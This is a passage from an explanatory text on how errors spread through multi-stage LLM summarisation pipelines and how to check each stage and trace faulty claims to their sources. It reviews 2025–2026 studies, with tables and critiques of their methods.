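The corrected estimate is 1,035, or 52%, with a 95% range of roughly 49% to 54%, so the evidence no longer establishes a majority. The summary should say "about half", or the reviewers should check more responses, starting with those the model labelled "opposed", which account for most of the uncertainty.

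The choice of denominator can matter more than the labelling errors. If 400 of the 2,000 responses did not discuss the plan, the same 1,035 people are 52% of all respondents and 65% of those who discussed it. Both percentages are correct, so readers need to know which one is being used. Neither measures public opinion, because people choose whether to answer consultations. Supporting the claim "Most residents opposed the plan" would require a survey with a proper sample.

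The citation for a claim like this should open the table of labels, with a link to each response. Quotations from individual responses are useful illustrations, but they should look different from evidence for the total, because readers may otherwise mistake two vivid quotations for proof.

### Claims that something is absent

The claim "no study reported harm" is harder to establish than a claim about most studies, because a single exception makes it false. An ordinary search can't establish it, because a system that reads only the top of a ranked list may miss a report of harm further down. In the 2025 TREC evaluation, no system found more than 24% of the known relevant passages in its first 100 results, although the questions were broad and some may have had more than 100 relevant passages.

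A claim of absence therefore requires a label for every document. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarisation, cites a review with a similar claim, that only one of 30 studies had analysed the risks to patients. No single paper could support this claim, so the reviewers had to check each of the 30 for a risk analysis.

The labels need to separate studies that looked for harm and found none from studies that did not report on it. If 40 studies measured side effects and found none, a doctor has some evidence that the treatment is safe. If only 3 of the 40 measured them, "no study reported harm" is still true but is very little evidence of safety. The summary should give both numbers: "None of the 3 studies that measured side effects found any; 37 did not report on them."

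A random audit works well for checking claims about what most studies found, but it is likely to miss a single exception. Suppose one of 200 studies reports a death and the model labels it "no harm". Reviewers who check 20 studies at random have a 10% chance of checking that study.

A better check goes through the whole collection a second time with a different method. A keyword search for "adverse", "bleeding", "death" and "withdrew" takes very little computing, and a second model prompted to look for any sign of harm is likely to make different mistakes from the first. People then read every document that either method flags. False alarms matter less than usual, because one real exception is enough to disprove the claim.

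The wording should also reflect what was searched and when. The system's records can support a claim such as "We found no reports of harm in the 200 studies, searched in full on 25 March", and readers can see from it what to check if a new study appears. If some files were unreadable scans, the sentence should give their number, because a report of harm could be in one of them.

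## How errors spread through pipelines of several model calls

Most large summaries come from a pipeline of several model calls. For example, a pipeline might label 2,000 consultation responses with one call each, then use more calls to turn the totals into prose. The later stages usually receive only the output of earlier stages, not the original documents, so they can repeat a mistake that can't be detected from their input.

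### What each handover discards

A typical pipeline for records or research has five stages:

| Stage | What it passes on | What the next stage no longer has |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Passages that match the request | The rest of the record |
| Extract | A list of facts from those passages | The sentences around each fact, and the facts left off the list |
| Note | Short notes that group the facts by subject | Exact wording, such as "possible", and often dates and source labels |
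| Draft | Connected prose | The separate facts and the documents they came from |
| Edit | A shorter, smoother text | Qualifications that looked like clutter |

Suppose such a pipeline summarises the apixaban record. The search finds all three notes, but the extraction stage lists the events without their dates. The note stage therefore has no record that the bleed came last, and writes "apixaban 2.5 mg after nosebleeds; earlier stopped for a gastrointestinal bleed". The drafting stage turns this into "The patient takes apixaban 2.5 mg and has a history of gastrointestinal bleeding", and the editing stage fixes the style. The error began when the extraction stage dropped the dates, and the last two stages received nothing that conflicts with it.

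*Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) measured which details tend to disappear. Gemini 3.0 Flash was given an invented 195-word news article containing 26 facts and other details, and told to share the important parts with the next AI agent. A fresh copy of the model then did the same with the result, and this continued for 100 steps. Across 100 such chains, an average of 8.8 of the 26 details survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. The name of the city always survived. Hedges such as "likely to increase" had a half-life of one step, and percentages, quotations and durations had half-lives of one to three. Some loss was inevitable because the model was told to share only the important parts, but a summarising pipeline usually gets a similar instruction.

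The tone changed too. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten texts about artificial sweeteners that ranged from very tentative to absolutely certain. The texts began between 2.4 and 7.2 on a 0-to-10 scale of assertiveness, and all ended close to 4.4. A pipeline like this will make a tentative finding sound firmer and an established one weaker. Readers found the relayed texts more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered fewer facts from them.

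A stage that condenses text must drop details before anyone knows which ones a reader will need. *From Lossy to Verified* (2026) describes a memory system for AI agents that answered 1,540 questions from stored summaries alone and got 378 wrong. Missing information caused 41.3% of the errors, more than any other cause. In one case, the question was which books Joanna had recommended to Nate, and the summary mentioned a fantasy series but not its title.

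### Five stages at 97%

Suppose each of five stages preserves 97% of the claims that reach it in a faithful form, and no stage repairs a claim that an earlier one spoiled. The share still faithful at the end is:

0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86

If each of five stages keeps 97% of claims faithful and later stages don't correct earlier errors, about 86% of claims are faithful at the end. A summary with sixty claims would then contain eight or nine unfaithful ones, although testing any single stage would reveal only about two. For 97% of claims to be faithful at the end, each stage would have to keep 99.4% faithful.

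The result also depends on whether the stages get the same claims wrong. If all five stages fail on the same 3%, 97% of the claims survive. If each stage fails on a different 3%, only 85% survive. Independent errors leave about 86%, which is close to the worst case. Real pipelines probably do somewhat better because their stages often fail on the same claims. Negations and relative dates are difficult for every model, and many pipelines use one model throughout.

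Later stages can also repair errors. If *f* is the share of claims that are faithful before a stage, and the stage repairs a fifth of the others, the share afterwards is:

0.97*f* + 0.2(1 − *f*)

Five such stages leave about 90% of claims faithful, and the share never falls below 87% however many stages follow.

Independence matters much more for the number of summaries that are entirely correct. If each of sixty claims had a separate 86% chance of being faithful, only about one summary in 9,000 would have no errors. Real errors cluster, so many more summaries will be error-free, but some will be very bad. For example, one wrong start date can produce a wrong treatment length and then a wrong conclusion about how well the patient tolerated the drug. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) found that unsupported content is disproportionately common towards the end of long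 summaries, so a reviewer who checks only the opening paragraphs will underestimate how much of the summary is unsupported.

### The Hallucination Snowball

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, followed individual errors through a pipeline. They used 140 questions about the finances of US companies and four agents, which are model calls with fixed roles:

1. The Researcher extracts figures from a company's filings.
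2. The Analyst calculates changes and ratios from those figures.
3. The Writer turns the analysis into 300 to 500 words of prose.
4. The Reviewer checks whether the text is consistent with itself.

Only the Researcher saw the filings. After it finished, a program changed 346 of its figures, moving dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. In the paper's illustration, Boeing's cost of goods sold changes from $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion. The Analyst calculates a rise of 8.3% from the false figure, the Writer attributes the rise to supply problems, and the Reviewer approves the result.

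Singh and Pawar looked for the false figures after each stage in two ways. GPT-4o, acting as an LLM judge, flagged whatever looked suspicious, without access to the filings. A simple matching program compared the numbers in the text with the correct ones. The table shows the percentage of the 346 figures that each method found:

| After | LLM judge | Matching program | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0 | 91.9 | 97.7 |
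| Analyst | 60.4 | 73.1 | 84.4 |
| Writer | 53.2 | 65.0 | 76.3 |
| Reviewer | 50.9 | 67.1 | 76.3 |

They then rebuilt the pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared three arrangements. The first had no checks, the second had a matching program after the last agent, and the third had the same program at each of the three handovers:

| | No check | Final check | Check at each handover |
|---|---|---|---|
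| False figures that reached the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports with no false figures | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than its method. They argue that each rewrite destroys information that a later check would need, so a check at the end comes too late.

### Timing or permission to correct

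The experiment doesn't establish this, because the final check could only record what it found, not change the report. The 60.7% and 58.4% therefore come from two runs of effectively the same pipeline, and the difference between them is presumably due to chance. The checks at the handovers, by contrast, sent corrections to the next agent. A fair comparison would let the final check correct the figures too, or send the report back to the Writer.

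In the first experiment, the matching program still found 67.1% of the false figures after the last stage, slightly more than it had found one stage earlier. Such a check, with the correct numbers available, could therefore still have caught most of them. The judge did worse because it could assess only whether the figures were plausible.

Detection may have fallen partly because some false figures had dropped out of the text. With no checks, the share of false figures still present in the Gemini pipeline fell from 96.8% after the Researcher to 92.2% after the Analyst, 65.9% after the Writer condensed the analysis, and 60.7% at the end. The detection rates divide by all 346 figures at every stage, so if the first pipeline lost figures in the same way, many of those counted as missed were no longer in the text. The paper reports that 23.7% of the false figures survived undetected, which is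 probably too high for this reason.

The same problem affects the paper's mathematical model. Singh and Pawar treat the share of figures that each handover check failed to flag as the chance that an error escapes it. The third check flagged only 10.7%, so they put the chance of escape at 89.3% and call errors at that point nearly irreversible. But by then the earlier checks had already helped to remove most of the false figures. Dividing by the figures still present gives a different picture, assuming that the checks flagged only those:

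| Check after | False figures still present | Flagged, as a share of all 346 | Flagged, as a share of those present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 96.8% | 75.4% | 78% |
| Analyst | 70.2% | 51.7% | 74% |
| Writer | 24.6% | 10.7% | 43% |

Errors do get harder to find once they are in prose, but the third check still caught more than two in five.

The model also multiplies the three escape rates, as if the checks made independent mistakes:

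0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106

On this calculation, the checks should together have missed 10.6% of the false figures, but they missed 23.1%. The first check caught 75.4%, and the other two raised the total to only 76.9%, catching 6% of what the first had missed. All three used the same matching rule, which Singh and Pawar report could fail when an agent rewrote "$71.2 billion" as "71.2B", so repeating the check added very little.

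Different language models share weaknesses too. In a further test, four other models looked for the false figures straight after the Researcher, again without the filings. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 95 of the 346, and the much larger Qwen3.5 missed 45. If their mistakes were independent, they would both have missed about 12 figures, but they both missed 30. All four models caught false percentages more often than false dollar amounts or other large numbers, which can be far from the true value and still look plausible. A second model is still useful as a reviewer, but multiplying the two miss rates can underestimate how many errors get past both.

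Singh and Pawar recommend prioritizing the first check, which is sensible because extracted figures are the easiest to compare with a source. However, they did not run the pipeline with that check alone. The first check flagged three quarters of the false figures, yet 70.2% were still in the Analyst's text, so the agents may have needed more than one warning. In 87 of 266 interventions, the check removed the false figure but the next agent never supplied the correct one, which probably explains much of the lower quality score.

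The 16.2% is also optimistic for a real system, because the planted errors were large and the matching program had the correct answers. Having those answers is why only one of its 266 interventions was a false alarm. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, small models from 2024 and 2025. Stronger models might make fewer mistakes of their own, but they too could not detect a false but plausible figure without the filings.

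### Reviewers without the original

Two studies using mathematics problems directly test how much access to the original problem matters. In *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a program added a wrong intermediate result to the first of four stages. The open model Qwen3-14B solved 21% of 120 problems when each later stage saw only the previous stage's output, and 60% when the three later stages also saw the original problem.

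The researchers also tried adding an inspector, an agent that looks for mistakes. Across four models, accuracy was 36 to 61 percentage points higher when the inspector could see the problem than when it could not. On the two Qwen models, the inspector that could not see the problem did not change any item's result. The Reviewer in the financial pipeline had the same limitation, since it could check whether a paragraph was internally consistent but not whether Boeing's costs were $63.1 billion.

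Whether later stages can see the original problem affects accuracy even when nobody plants an error. *The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) varied only this access and kept the model, stages and prompts the same. In the worst case, gemma-3-12B solved 15.0% of problems without access and 55.5% with it, while a single call to the same model solved 79.5%. The newer gemma-4-12B still lost 37 points.

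Much of the loss came from the wording of one instruction. When the first stage had to list "the numerical quantities given and exactly what is asked", gemma-3-12B lost 36.5 points in one pipeline. When that stage also had to include every stated relationship between the quantities, the loss fell to 7.0. A medical equivalent is the list "apixaban, 5 mg, 2.5 mg, nosebleeds, gastrointestinal bleed", which includes every item without showing which event changed the dose and which ended the treatment.

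Bu and colleagues found that if a system can show the original to only one later stage, it should be the stage just after the handover that loses the most information. On all seven models they tested, this worked better than showing it to the stage before the loss.

All of these were small open models working on mathematics problems short enough to fit easily into every prompt. A patient's record or a court file may be too long for that, in which case a summarising pipeline would have to search it again at each stage for the passages it needs.

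### Summaries of summaries

Systems often summarise very long documents by hierarchical merging. They cut the text into chunks, summarise each one, and then combine neighbouring summaries into new ones until only one remains. A court file of 156,000 tokens makes about twenty chunks of 8,000 tokens. If each chunk's summary is about 1,000 tokens long and each merge can take 8,000 tokens of input, a fact from the file is rewritten three times before it reaches the reader.

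Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, tried adding passages from the source at each merge. They used Llama 3.1 models on US federal court cases and recent novels. For one novel they checked every claim in the summaries by hand:

| Method | Correct | Contradicts the book | Not in the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass over the text, cut to fit | 60.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
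| Ordinary merging | 59.1% | 27.3% | 13.6% |
| Merging with source passages added | 72.7% | 18.2% | 9.1% |
| Merging source passages instead of summaries | 48.8% | 23.3% | 27.9% |

The passages helped only when they accompanied the summaries. On their own, they led the model towards minor details such as casual dialogue. The improvement from 59.1% to 72.7% also rests on little data. The percentages fit summaries of 22 or 44 claims, so the gain is three or six claims in one book. On the court cases, the larger model's score for agreement with expert summaries rose only from 48.2 to 49.7. The comparison with a single pass also does not show that ordinary merging made the summary of this novel less accurate overall, although more of its errors were contradictions.

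The clearest evidence that repeated summarising does harm comes from *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026), in which models played 56 small text games whose rules they had to work out. In one arrangement, a single agent played a game eight times and remembered everything. In another, a chain of eight agents played once each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters, based on the previous note and its own game. All six models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, did worse in the chain than as a single agent.

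Liu then let the writer of each note read the full record of all earlier games, with the same limit on the note's length. On the ten games where GPT-6.1 Sol had lost the most, its average score rose from 1.65 to 3.47 out of 5, compared with 4.24 for the agent that remembered everything. For GPT-6 Astra, the change recovered 82% of the loss on its ten worst games. A longer note also helped, but more elaborate instructions to the writer made little difference.

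When a note contained a wrong statement, the next note corrected it only 16% of the time for GPT-6.1 Sol and 20% for GPT-6 Astra. Wrong statements were uncommon, though, and the bigger problem was rules that no agent had yet worked out.

The size of this loss won't carry over to summaries, because rules that take several games to discover are unlike facts already written in a document. The cause may still apply, because some facts look important only next to others. A stage that summarises Note B alone might leave out the nosebleeds as minor. When Note B is read with Note C, the nosebleeds become the first sign of a bleeding problem, but a later stage that has only the summary of Note B can't put them back. It is safer to write each new summary from the source, or at least to keep the source where the writing stage can consult it.

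Splitting a document can still be better than reading it all at once. *Cluster-Aware Dual-Level Test Specification Generation for Large-Scale Automotive Software Requirements* (2026) compared three ways of summarising groups of requirements, and three engineers rated the results from 1 to 5. Map-reduce, which summarises batches separately and then combines the results, scored 4.30 for completeness and 4.34 for preserving figures. A single pass scored about 3.2 and 3.4, and a recursive method scored in between. When a long input makes a model skip material, the benefit of reading each part more carefully can outweigh what is lost when the summaries are combined.

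How much a small error in an intermediate summary matters also depends on the application. *DTCRS* (2026), which answers questions from a tree of summaries, cites earlier work in which slight hallucinations in the summaries did not significantly affect the answers. Such errors may be acceptable for a question about a plot, but even a slight error in a dose can be serious.

### When later stages repair errors

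In *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026), errors became less common along the chain. The researchers ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten general topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Unlike the agents in the financial pipeline, each agent received the original request and all earlier answers. Their hallucination score, which runs from 0 (best) to 1, fell from 0.422 to 0.272 over three agents.

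The researchers also matched claims from one agent's answer to the next. The next agent corrected 35.2%, improved 19.4% that remained partly wrong, left errors unchanged in 21.3% and made them worse in 7.3%. It deleted another 11.4%, and in 3.8% it spoiled or needlessly removed a correct claim. Factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769, so part of the better score came from saying less.

The fall from 0.422 to 0.272 also mixes the effect of an agent's position with the effect of the model used. The reported averages for models and positions match exactly, which means that GPT-5.3 always went first in the main experiment and LLaMA-3-70B always went third. In a separate comparison that varied the order, the final score was about 0.27 with LLaMA last and about 0.33 with GPT-5.3 last, so the choice of the last model explains a good part of the result. But GPT-5.3 had scored about 0.42 when it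 went first, which suggests that the earlier answers helped it.

The agents had no documents, so this tested general knowledge rather than grounding. A single call with retrieved documents had a worse hallucination score than the three-agent chain but higher accuracy, at about 0.80 to 0.82 in the paper's two comparisons. *ReSUM* (2026) gives an example closer to a summarising pipeline, in which a planning mistake led to incomplete retrieval and then to an incomplete summary. A critique agent flagged the gap, and later rounds fixed such problems by planning and searching again, which brought in text missing from the first draft.

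### More searching and weaker support

Research agents also lengthen their pipelines by searching many times before they write. Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models, and for 12 of them more than 94% of the links worked. But the cited sources supported the claims in only 39% to 77% of citations from the 11 leading commercial models, and in 24% to 51% from the three open ones.

They also varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches and page visits, for two models. The percentage of citations whose source supported the claim was:

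| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 69.2 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 70 | 35.5 | 61.7 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 58.7 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, meaning that a model given more material is more likely to attach a fact to the wrong source. This is plausible, and support fell for both models, but the two curves have very different shapes. GPT-5.4's support fell mostly between 2 and 10 calls and between 100 and 150, while Opus's declined gradually and had almost levelled off by 50.

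The scoring may account for some of the decline. The paper doesn't state how much of each source the judge of support saw. If it had the same 5,000-character limit as the judge of relevance, it would have rejected any claim drawn from text beyond that limit, and an agent that searches more may open more long documents. A report based on more searching may also have longer passages before each citation, which would have caused the scoring program to apply more citations to sentences they were not meant to cover.

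The paper also doesn't report the number of citations at each depth. The first row could come from as few as 14 citations for GPT-5.4 and 5 for Opus, which would make the starting points very uncertain. A team can settle these questions for its own system by running the same requests at two or three search limits, counting the citations, and giving the judge the full text of each source.

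## Checking each stage and tracing a faulty claim to its origin

There are two ways to check a pipeline. A final check compares the finished summary with the original sources. A stage check compares one stage's output with its input, so a five-stage pipeline needs several stage checks.

The final check is the more direct test of whether a summary is grounded, because it doesn't depend on the intermediate stages. But it requires searching the whole collection for evidence of each claim, and when it flags a claim, the builder still doesn't know which stage to repair. A stage check often covers only a page of notes, and a failure identifies the stage. A pass is weaker evidence that the summary is grounded, because the stage may have been faithful to an input that was already wrong. Whether passing every stage check is as good as passing the final check depends on how strict each stage check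 is.

### When stage checks add up

Text A strictly supports text B if a reader who accepts A must also accept B. If A strictly supports B and B strictly supports C, then A strictly supports C. So if every stage passes a strict check, the sources support the final text, and nobody has to compare the two directly.

This stops working as soon as a check accepts text that is "mostly supported". Suppose a two-stage pipeline processes the apixaban record. The first stage writes a note from the three documents, and the second writes the summary from that note alone:

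- **Note:** Apixaban 5 mg twice daily started on 2 March for atrial fibrillation, cut to 2.5 mg on 9 March after nosebleeds, and continued since.
- **Summary:** The patient remains on apixaban 2.5 mg.

The record supports five of the note's six details: the starting dose, the date, the reason, the cut and the nosebleeds. Only "continued since" is wrong. A strict check rejects the note, but a check that requires support for only most of the details passes it. The summary then passes any check against the note, because the note fully supports it. The summary still contradicts the record, because the second stage happened to keep the one wrong detail. A high score at the first stage therefore doesn't ensure that the summary is accurate.

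Checks that accept likely conclusions fail in a similar way. Note C, "Apixaban stopped after a gastrointestinal bleed", makes it likely that the patient has atrial fibrillation, since that is the most common reason to prescribe the drug. Atrial fibrillation in turn makes it likely that a patient takes an anticoagulant, but Note C is hardly evidence that this patient takes one.

Even strict support checks miss two kinds of error. The first involves words whose meaning depends on the date. On 5 March, a stage can correctly write that the patient "takes" 5 mg twice daily. If a later stage copies the sentence on 25 March, the earlier text appears to support it in full, but "takes" now refers to a different day. Including the date in each claim prevents this. The second is omission, which support checks can't detect at any stage, so each stage also needs a coverage check against the same list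 of required facts.

### Following one claim back to the sources

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *VeriTrail*, describe a method that doesn't need the chain to hold, because it tests the same claim at every level of the pipeline:

1. Store every text the pipeline produces, with a link to each text that went into it.
2. Split the final text into claims, using Claimify.
3. Take the texts that the last stage received. A language model picks out the sentences that bear on the claim and returns their numbers, so software can confirm that they exist.
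4. The model decides whether this evidence fully supports the claim, doesn't fully support it, or is inconclusive.
5. Go back one level. If the claim had support, look only at the inputs of the texts that supplied the evidence. If it didn't, look at the inputs of every text just checked, in case step 3 missed something.
6. Stop at the original sources, or after *q* failures in a row.

If the claim turns out to be unsupported, the error probably began in the earliest texts in the pipeline that support it. For example, the pipeline's note supports the claim "On 25 March, the patient was taking apixaban 2.5 mg", but the three original documents don't, so the note-writing stage is the likely origin. If even the texts given to the final stage don't support the claim, the final stage introduced it.

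Metropolitansky and Larson tested this on 734 claims from summaries of 22 books and 560 claims from answers about 1,479 news articles. The table shows the percentage of unsupported claims each method caught and the percentage of its flags that were correct. Tracing and the search method both used GPT-4o.

| Method | Books: caught | Books: flags right | News: caught | News: flags right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
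| Tracing, *q* = 1 | 86.5 | 44.1 | 89.8 | 55.1 |
| Tracing, *q* = 3 | 70.8 | 75.6 | 55.9 | 84.5 |
| Search the sources, then judge | 69.8 | 39.6 | 57.5 | 66.4 |
| MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) | 60.4 | 29.9 | 43.3 | 75.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, all sources at once | 31.2 | 33.7 | 70.1 | 29.4 |

The setting *q* works like a threshold. With *q* = 1, the method stops at the first failure, so it catches more errors but also rejects claims whose evidence it overlooked. A hospital would probably choose *q* = 1 and accept the extra flags.

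Tracing may not be the main reason the method works well. When Metropolitansky and Larson kept the tracing but chose the evidence by ordinary similarity search, the method did worse than a direct search of the sources on the books but better on the news. Having a model read for evidence evidently matters a lot. They did not test having a model read only the original sources, so a team that needs only a verdict might do as well without tracing.

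The cost of tracing a claim depends heavily on the model. It was $0.90 to $2.12 per claim with GPT-4o, compared with $1.65 to $2.41 for human annotation. With Gemini 2.5 Flash it was $0.09 to $0.14, or about $5 to $8 for a summary with sixty claims. One of the pipelines produced over 100,000 intermediate texts, but the method read only about 1% of the stored texts per claim, even with *q* = 3.

The method's findings about where errors began are less certain than its findings about which claims are faulty. In the book summaries, it attributed 47% of the errors it caught to the middle of three summarising stages. Different versions of the method gave similar distributions, but they could all share the same bias, and no human labels confirmed where the errors had begun.

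### A test for each agent

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) check each stage of deep research systems to find where citation errors originate. These systems divide the work among several agents. A searcher fetches web pages and condenses them, a researcher writes notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report.

The method begins with a final check, which finds the sentences in the report that need a citation but whose citations don't support them. For each of these, it tests the agent that wrote the sentence against that agent's own inputs:

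1. **Find the supporting spans.** A language model copies every passage in the inputs that supports the sentence. Software confirms that the copies are exact, and the model checks whether they support the whole sentence together. If the inputs don't, the error is a hallucination.
2. **Drop the uncited spans.** The model works out which citations belong to each span, since a citation may stand elsewhere in the paragraph. The method removes spans that have none and tests support again.
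3. **Test the citations.** It keeps only those spans whose citations all appear on the sentence as well, and tests support a third time.
4. **Go back a stage.** If the sentence passes, the method moves to the agent that produced each remaining span and runs the same test on the sentence containing it. It stops when it finds an error or reaches an original document.

The first three steps can produce four types of error. In these examples, an agent received the note "Apixaban started 2 March [A]. Dose cut to 2.5 mg after nosebleeds [B]. Cardiology review due in April."

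| Error | Definition | Example of what the agent writes |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The inputs don't fully support the sentence. | Apixaban started on 2 March for a blood clot [A]. |
| Uncited input reliance | The inputs support the sentence, but only with the help of text that has no citation. | A cardiology review is due in April [B]. |
| Uncited output | Cited text supports the sentence, but the sentence has no citation. | Apixaban started on 2 March. |
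| Insufficient citations | The sentence has citations, but lacks some that its supporting text carried. | The dose fell to 2.5 mg after nosebleeds [A]. |

Short extracts copied from a single page get a simpler test, which checks only whether the page supports the extract or whether taking it out of context has changed its meaning.

If a span cites two sources, the sentence has to cite both, which is too strict when either would be enough. The test for support is too lenient, because its prompt defines "fully supported" as "Most information in the statement is supported by or extracted from the documents". The span-extraction prompt is meant to capture every factual claim, but the later tests rely on the weaker rule. This is the "mostly supported" standard that fails in the apixaban example, so a wrong detail could pass through every stage without the method attributing the error to any of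 them. A builder who reuses the method should change that definition first.

### Where three research systems went wrong

Hirsch and colleagues applied the method to AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the three highest-ranked open-source systems on a benchmark for research reports in May 2026. They used 20 questions and sampled up to ten sentences per agent for each. GPT-5 mini was the judge. All figures are percentages:

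| | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Citation recall of the final reports** | 58.7 | 28.5 | 7.1 |
| **Sampled output with an error** | | | |
| Searcher, extracts from one page | 3.8 | 6.4 | – |
| Searcher, summaries | 62.0 | 0.9 | 14.9 |
| Researcher | 70.8 | 46.6 | 50.0 |
| Reporter (drafts chapters) | – | 61.6 | – |
| Orchestrator | 30.9 | 16.8 | 92.5 |
| **Final errors that began with the orchestrator** | 84.7 | 52.6 | 100 |

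Agents that condensed one page at a time made the fewest mistakes. AI-Q's searcher summaries failed far more often than those of the other two systems, and were the only ones to combine several pages. The difference in failure rate between AI-Q's extracts (3.8%) and its researcher (70.8%) is partly due to the tests, because an extract can fail in only one way and a researcher's sentence can fail in four. But 79% of the researcher's mistakes were hallucinations, so more than half of its sentences would have failed even if support were the only test. The researcher also ran on a small open model, while the orchestrator used GPT-5.2.

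AI-Q's orchestrator made errors less than half as often as its researcher, but 84.7% of the errors in the final reports originated with the orchestrator. Every sentence in a report comes from the orchestrator, while some of what the researchers write is left out. About 70% of the orchestrator's errors involved citations, and the rest were hallucinations.

The order of the search also biases the results towards blaming the orchestrator. The method works backwards from the end and stops at the first error it finds, so it identifies the last agent that made a mistake. If a researcher invents a fact and the orchestrator then drops the citation, the method attributes the error to the orchestrator and does not count the invented fact. The researcher's true share is therefore probably higher than the reported 14.8%.

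The other two systems failed in different ways. Nearly all of MS-Agent's final errors concerned citations, and some of its reports cited internal note labels that readers can't interpret. Each note stores its sources' addresses, so ordinary software could replace the labels with those addresses, which might raise the 28.5% considerably. TrajectoryKit used one small model for everything, and 95% of its final errors were hallucinations. Its orchestrator repeatedly attached invented, precise statistics to real sources. A stronger model might help TrajectoryKit more than a better check would, but a comparison of three systems that differ in many ways can't establish this.

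In one of the chains Hirsch and colleagues traced, AI-Q's researcher invented a procedure for scheduling the size of a computer cluster, including commands that don't exist, and cited the real manual. The orchestrator condensed this into general advice about "scheduled bounds" and kept the citation. Its sentence was faithful to the researcher's note, so a check on the orchestrator alone would have passed it. The vaguer wording also removed the fake commands, which were the easiest part for a reader to disprove.

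### Two small fixes, and the limits of the evidence

Hirsch and colleagues used the diagnosis to try two changes to AI-Q, separately, on 50 questions. The first gave the orchestrator the original extracts instead of the researchers' notes. The second added one sentence to its instructions, telling it not to use information without citations. The ranges are standard errors:

| | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
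|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 64.5 ± 3.9 | 87.6 ± 3.0 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Extracts instead of notes | 69.7 ± 4.1 | 94.1 ± 2.0 | 52.4 ± 0.7 |
| Added instruction | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 91.0 ± 2.3 | 52.6 ± 0.6 |

Both changes raised recall by about five points, but chance could explain the gains, because the difference between two such averages has a standard error of five to six points if the averages are independent. All three versions answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison might show whether the gains are real. The rise in precision from 87.6 to 94.1 is somewhat more convincing.

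A second trace suggests that the added instruction partly replaced one kind of citation error with another. Sentences without any citation fell from 48% of the orchestrator's errors to 13%, but citation errors of all kinds fell only from 70% to 60%. Other citation errors, such as incomplete citations, therefore rose from about 22% to 47% of its errors.

The trace depends on an LLM judge, which has the same weaknesses here as elsewhere. On 50 sentences from AI-Q reports, the judge's label matched the one human annotators agreed on 76% of the time, though with so few sentences the true rate could be anywhere from about 63% to 86%. The supporting spans matched in 75% of relevant cases. These sentences tested only the first step of the trace, but Hirsch and colleagues argue that the result validates the whole trace because going back a stage requires no new kind of judgment. Tracing an error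 to the researcher requires a correct verdict on the orchestrator and then another on the researcher. If each verdict is right 76% of the time, independently, both are right only 58% of the time. A team can use such traces to find the weakest agent, but should read the log before blaming an agent for a particular sentence.

A simpler approach is to give a model the full log and ask which step went wrong. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang et al., 2026) tested this with 13 models on 693 logs of agents answering questions and using tools. It defines the responsible step as the earliest one whose correction would have led to the right answer, the opposite of the rule that blames the last agent. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the step in 41.1% of cases, compared with 8.7% for guessing. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 40.3% on logs of up to five steps to 23.9% on logs of eleven or more.

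These scores understate what the models could do on ordinary logs, because Liu and colleagues removed every log on which four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all agreed. People also found the task hard, choosing the same step 77.9% of the time before discussing it. Newer models would presumably do better, but the fact that scores decline with length is a good reason to ask many small questions about neighbouring stages instead of one question about everything.

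*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) describes a third option, which links claims and actions in a graph and traces each hallucination back to its origin. The method only links errors that a detector has already found, so if the detector misses the first error, the trace will stop at the second.

### Carrying provenance from the start

All these methods reconstruct a sentence's history after the pipeline has finished. A pipeline can instead carry the source of each claim along with it. CAMS, the summariser that Guan built to report disagreements between news articles, does this with the claims and quotations that it extracts before writing:

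1. A program finds each claim's quotation in the document and stores its start and end, because language models miscount positions. It drops the claim if it can't find a close match.
2. Each group of equivalent claims gets a short label, such as g3, and keeps the spans of all its members.
3. The writing model receives only the selected claims and their labels, and has to end every sentence with the labels it used.
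4. Software looks up each label in the stored table and attaches the spans. It deletes any sentence whose labels it can't read.
5. A checker tests whether the spans support the sentence as a whole and each fact in it. The system tries up to two repairs and then deletes the sentence.

For the apixaban record, g1 might label the start of treatment in Note A, g2 the dose cut in Note B and g3 the end of treatment in Note C. The model writes "Apixaban started on 2 March and stopped on 14 March after a gastrointestinal bleed [g1, g3]", and the software turns the labels into links to the exact sentences in Notes A and C.

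This guarantees that every sentence in the summary can be traced to at least one real span of source text. The guarantee holds however badly the models perform, because the last step looks up each label's span in a table. It is also easy to obtain, as Guan points out, since any pipeline that requires labels and stores the table has it.

It doesn't guarantee that the text at the other end supports the sentence. "The patient takes apixaban 5 mg twice daily [g1]" satisfies it perfectly. Guan measured how often the steps before writing go wrong on news articles:

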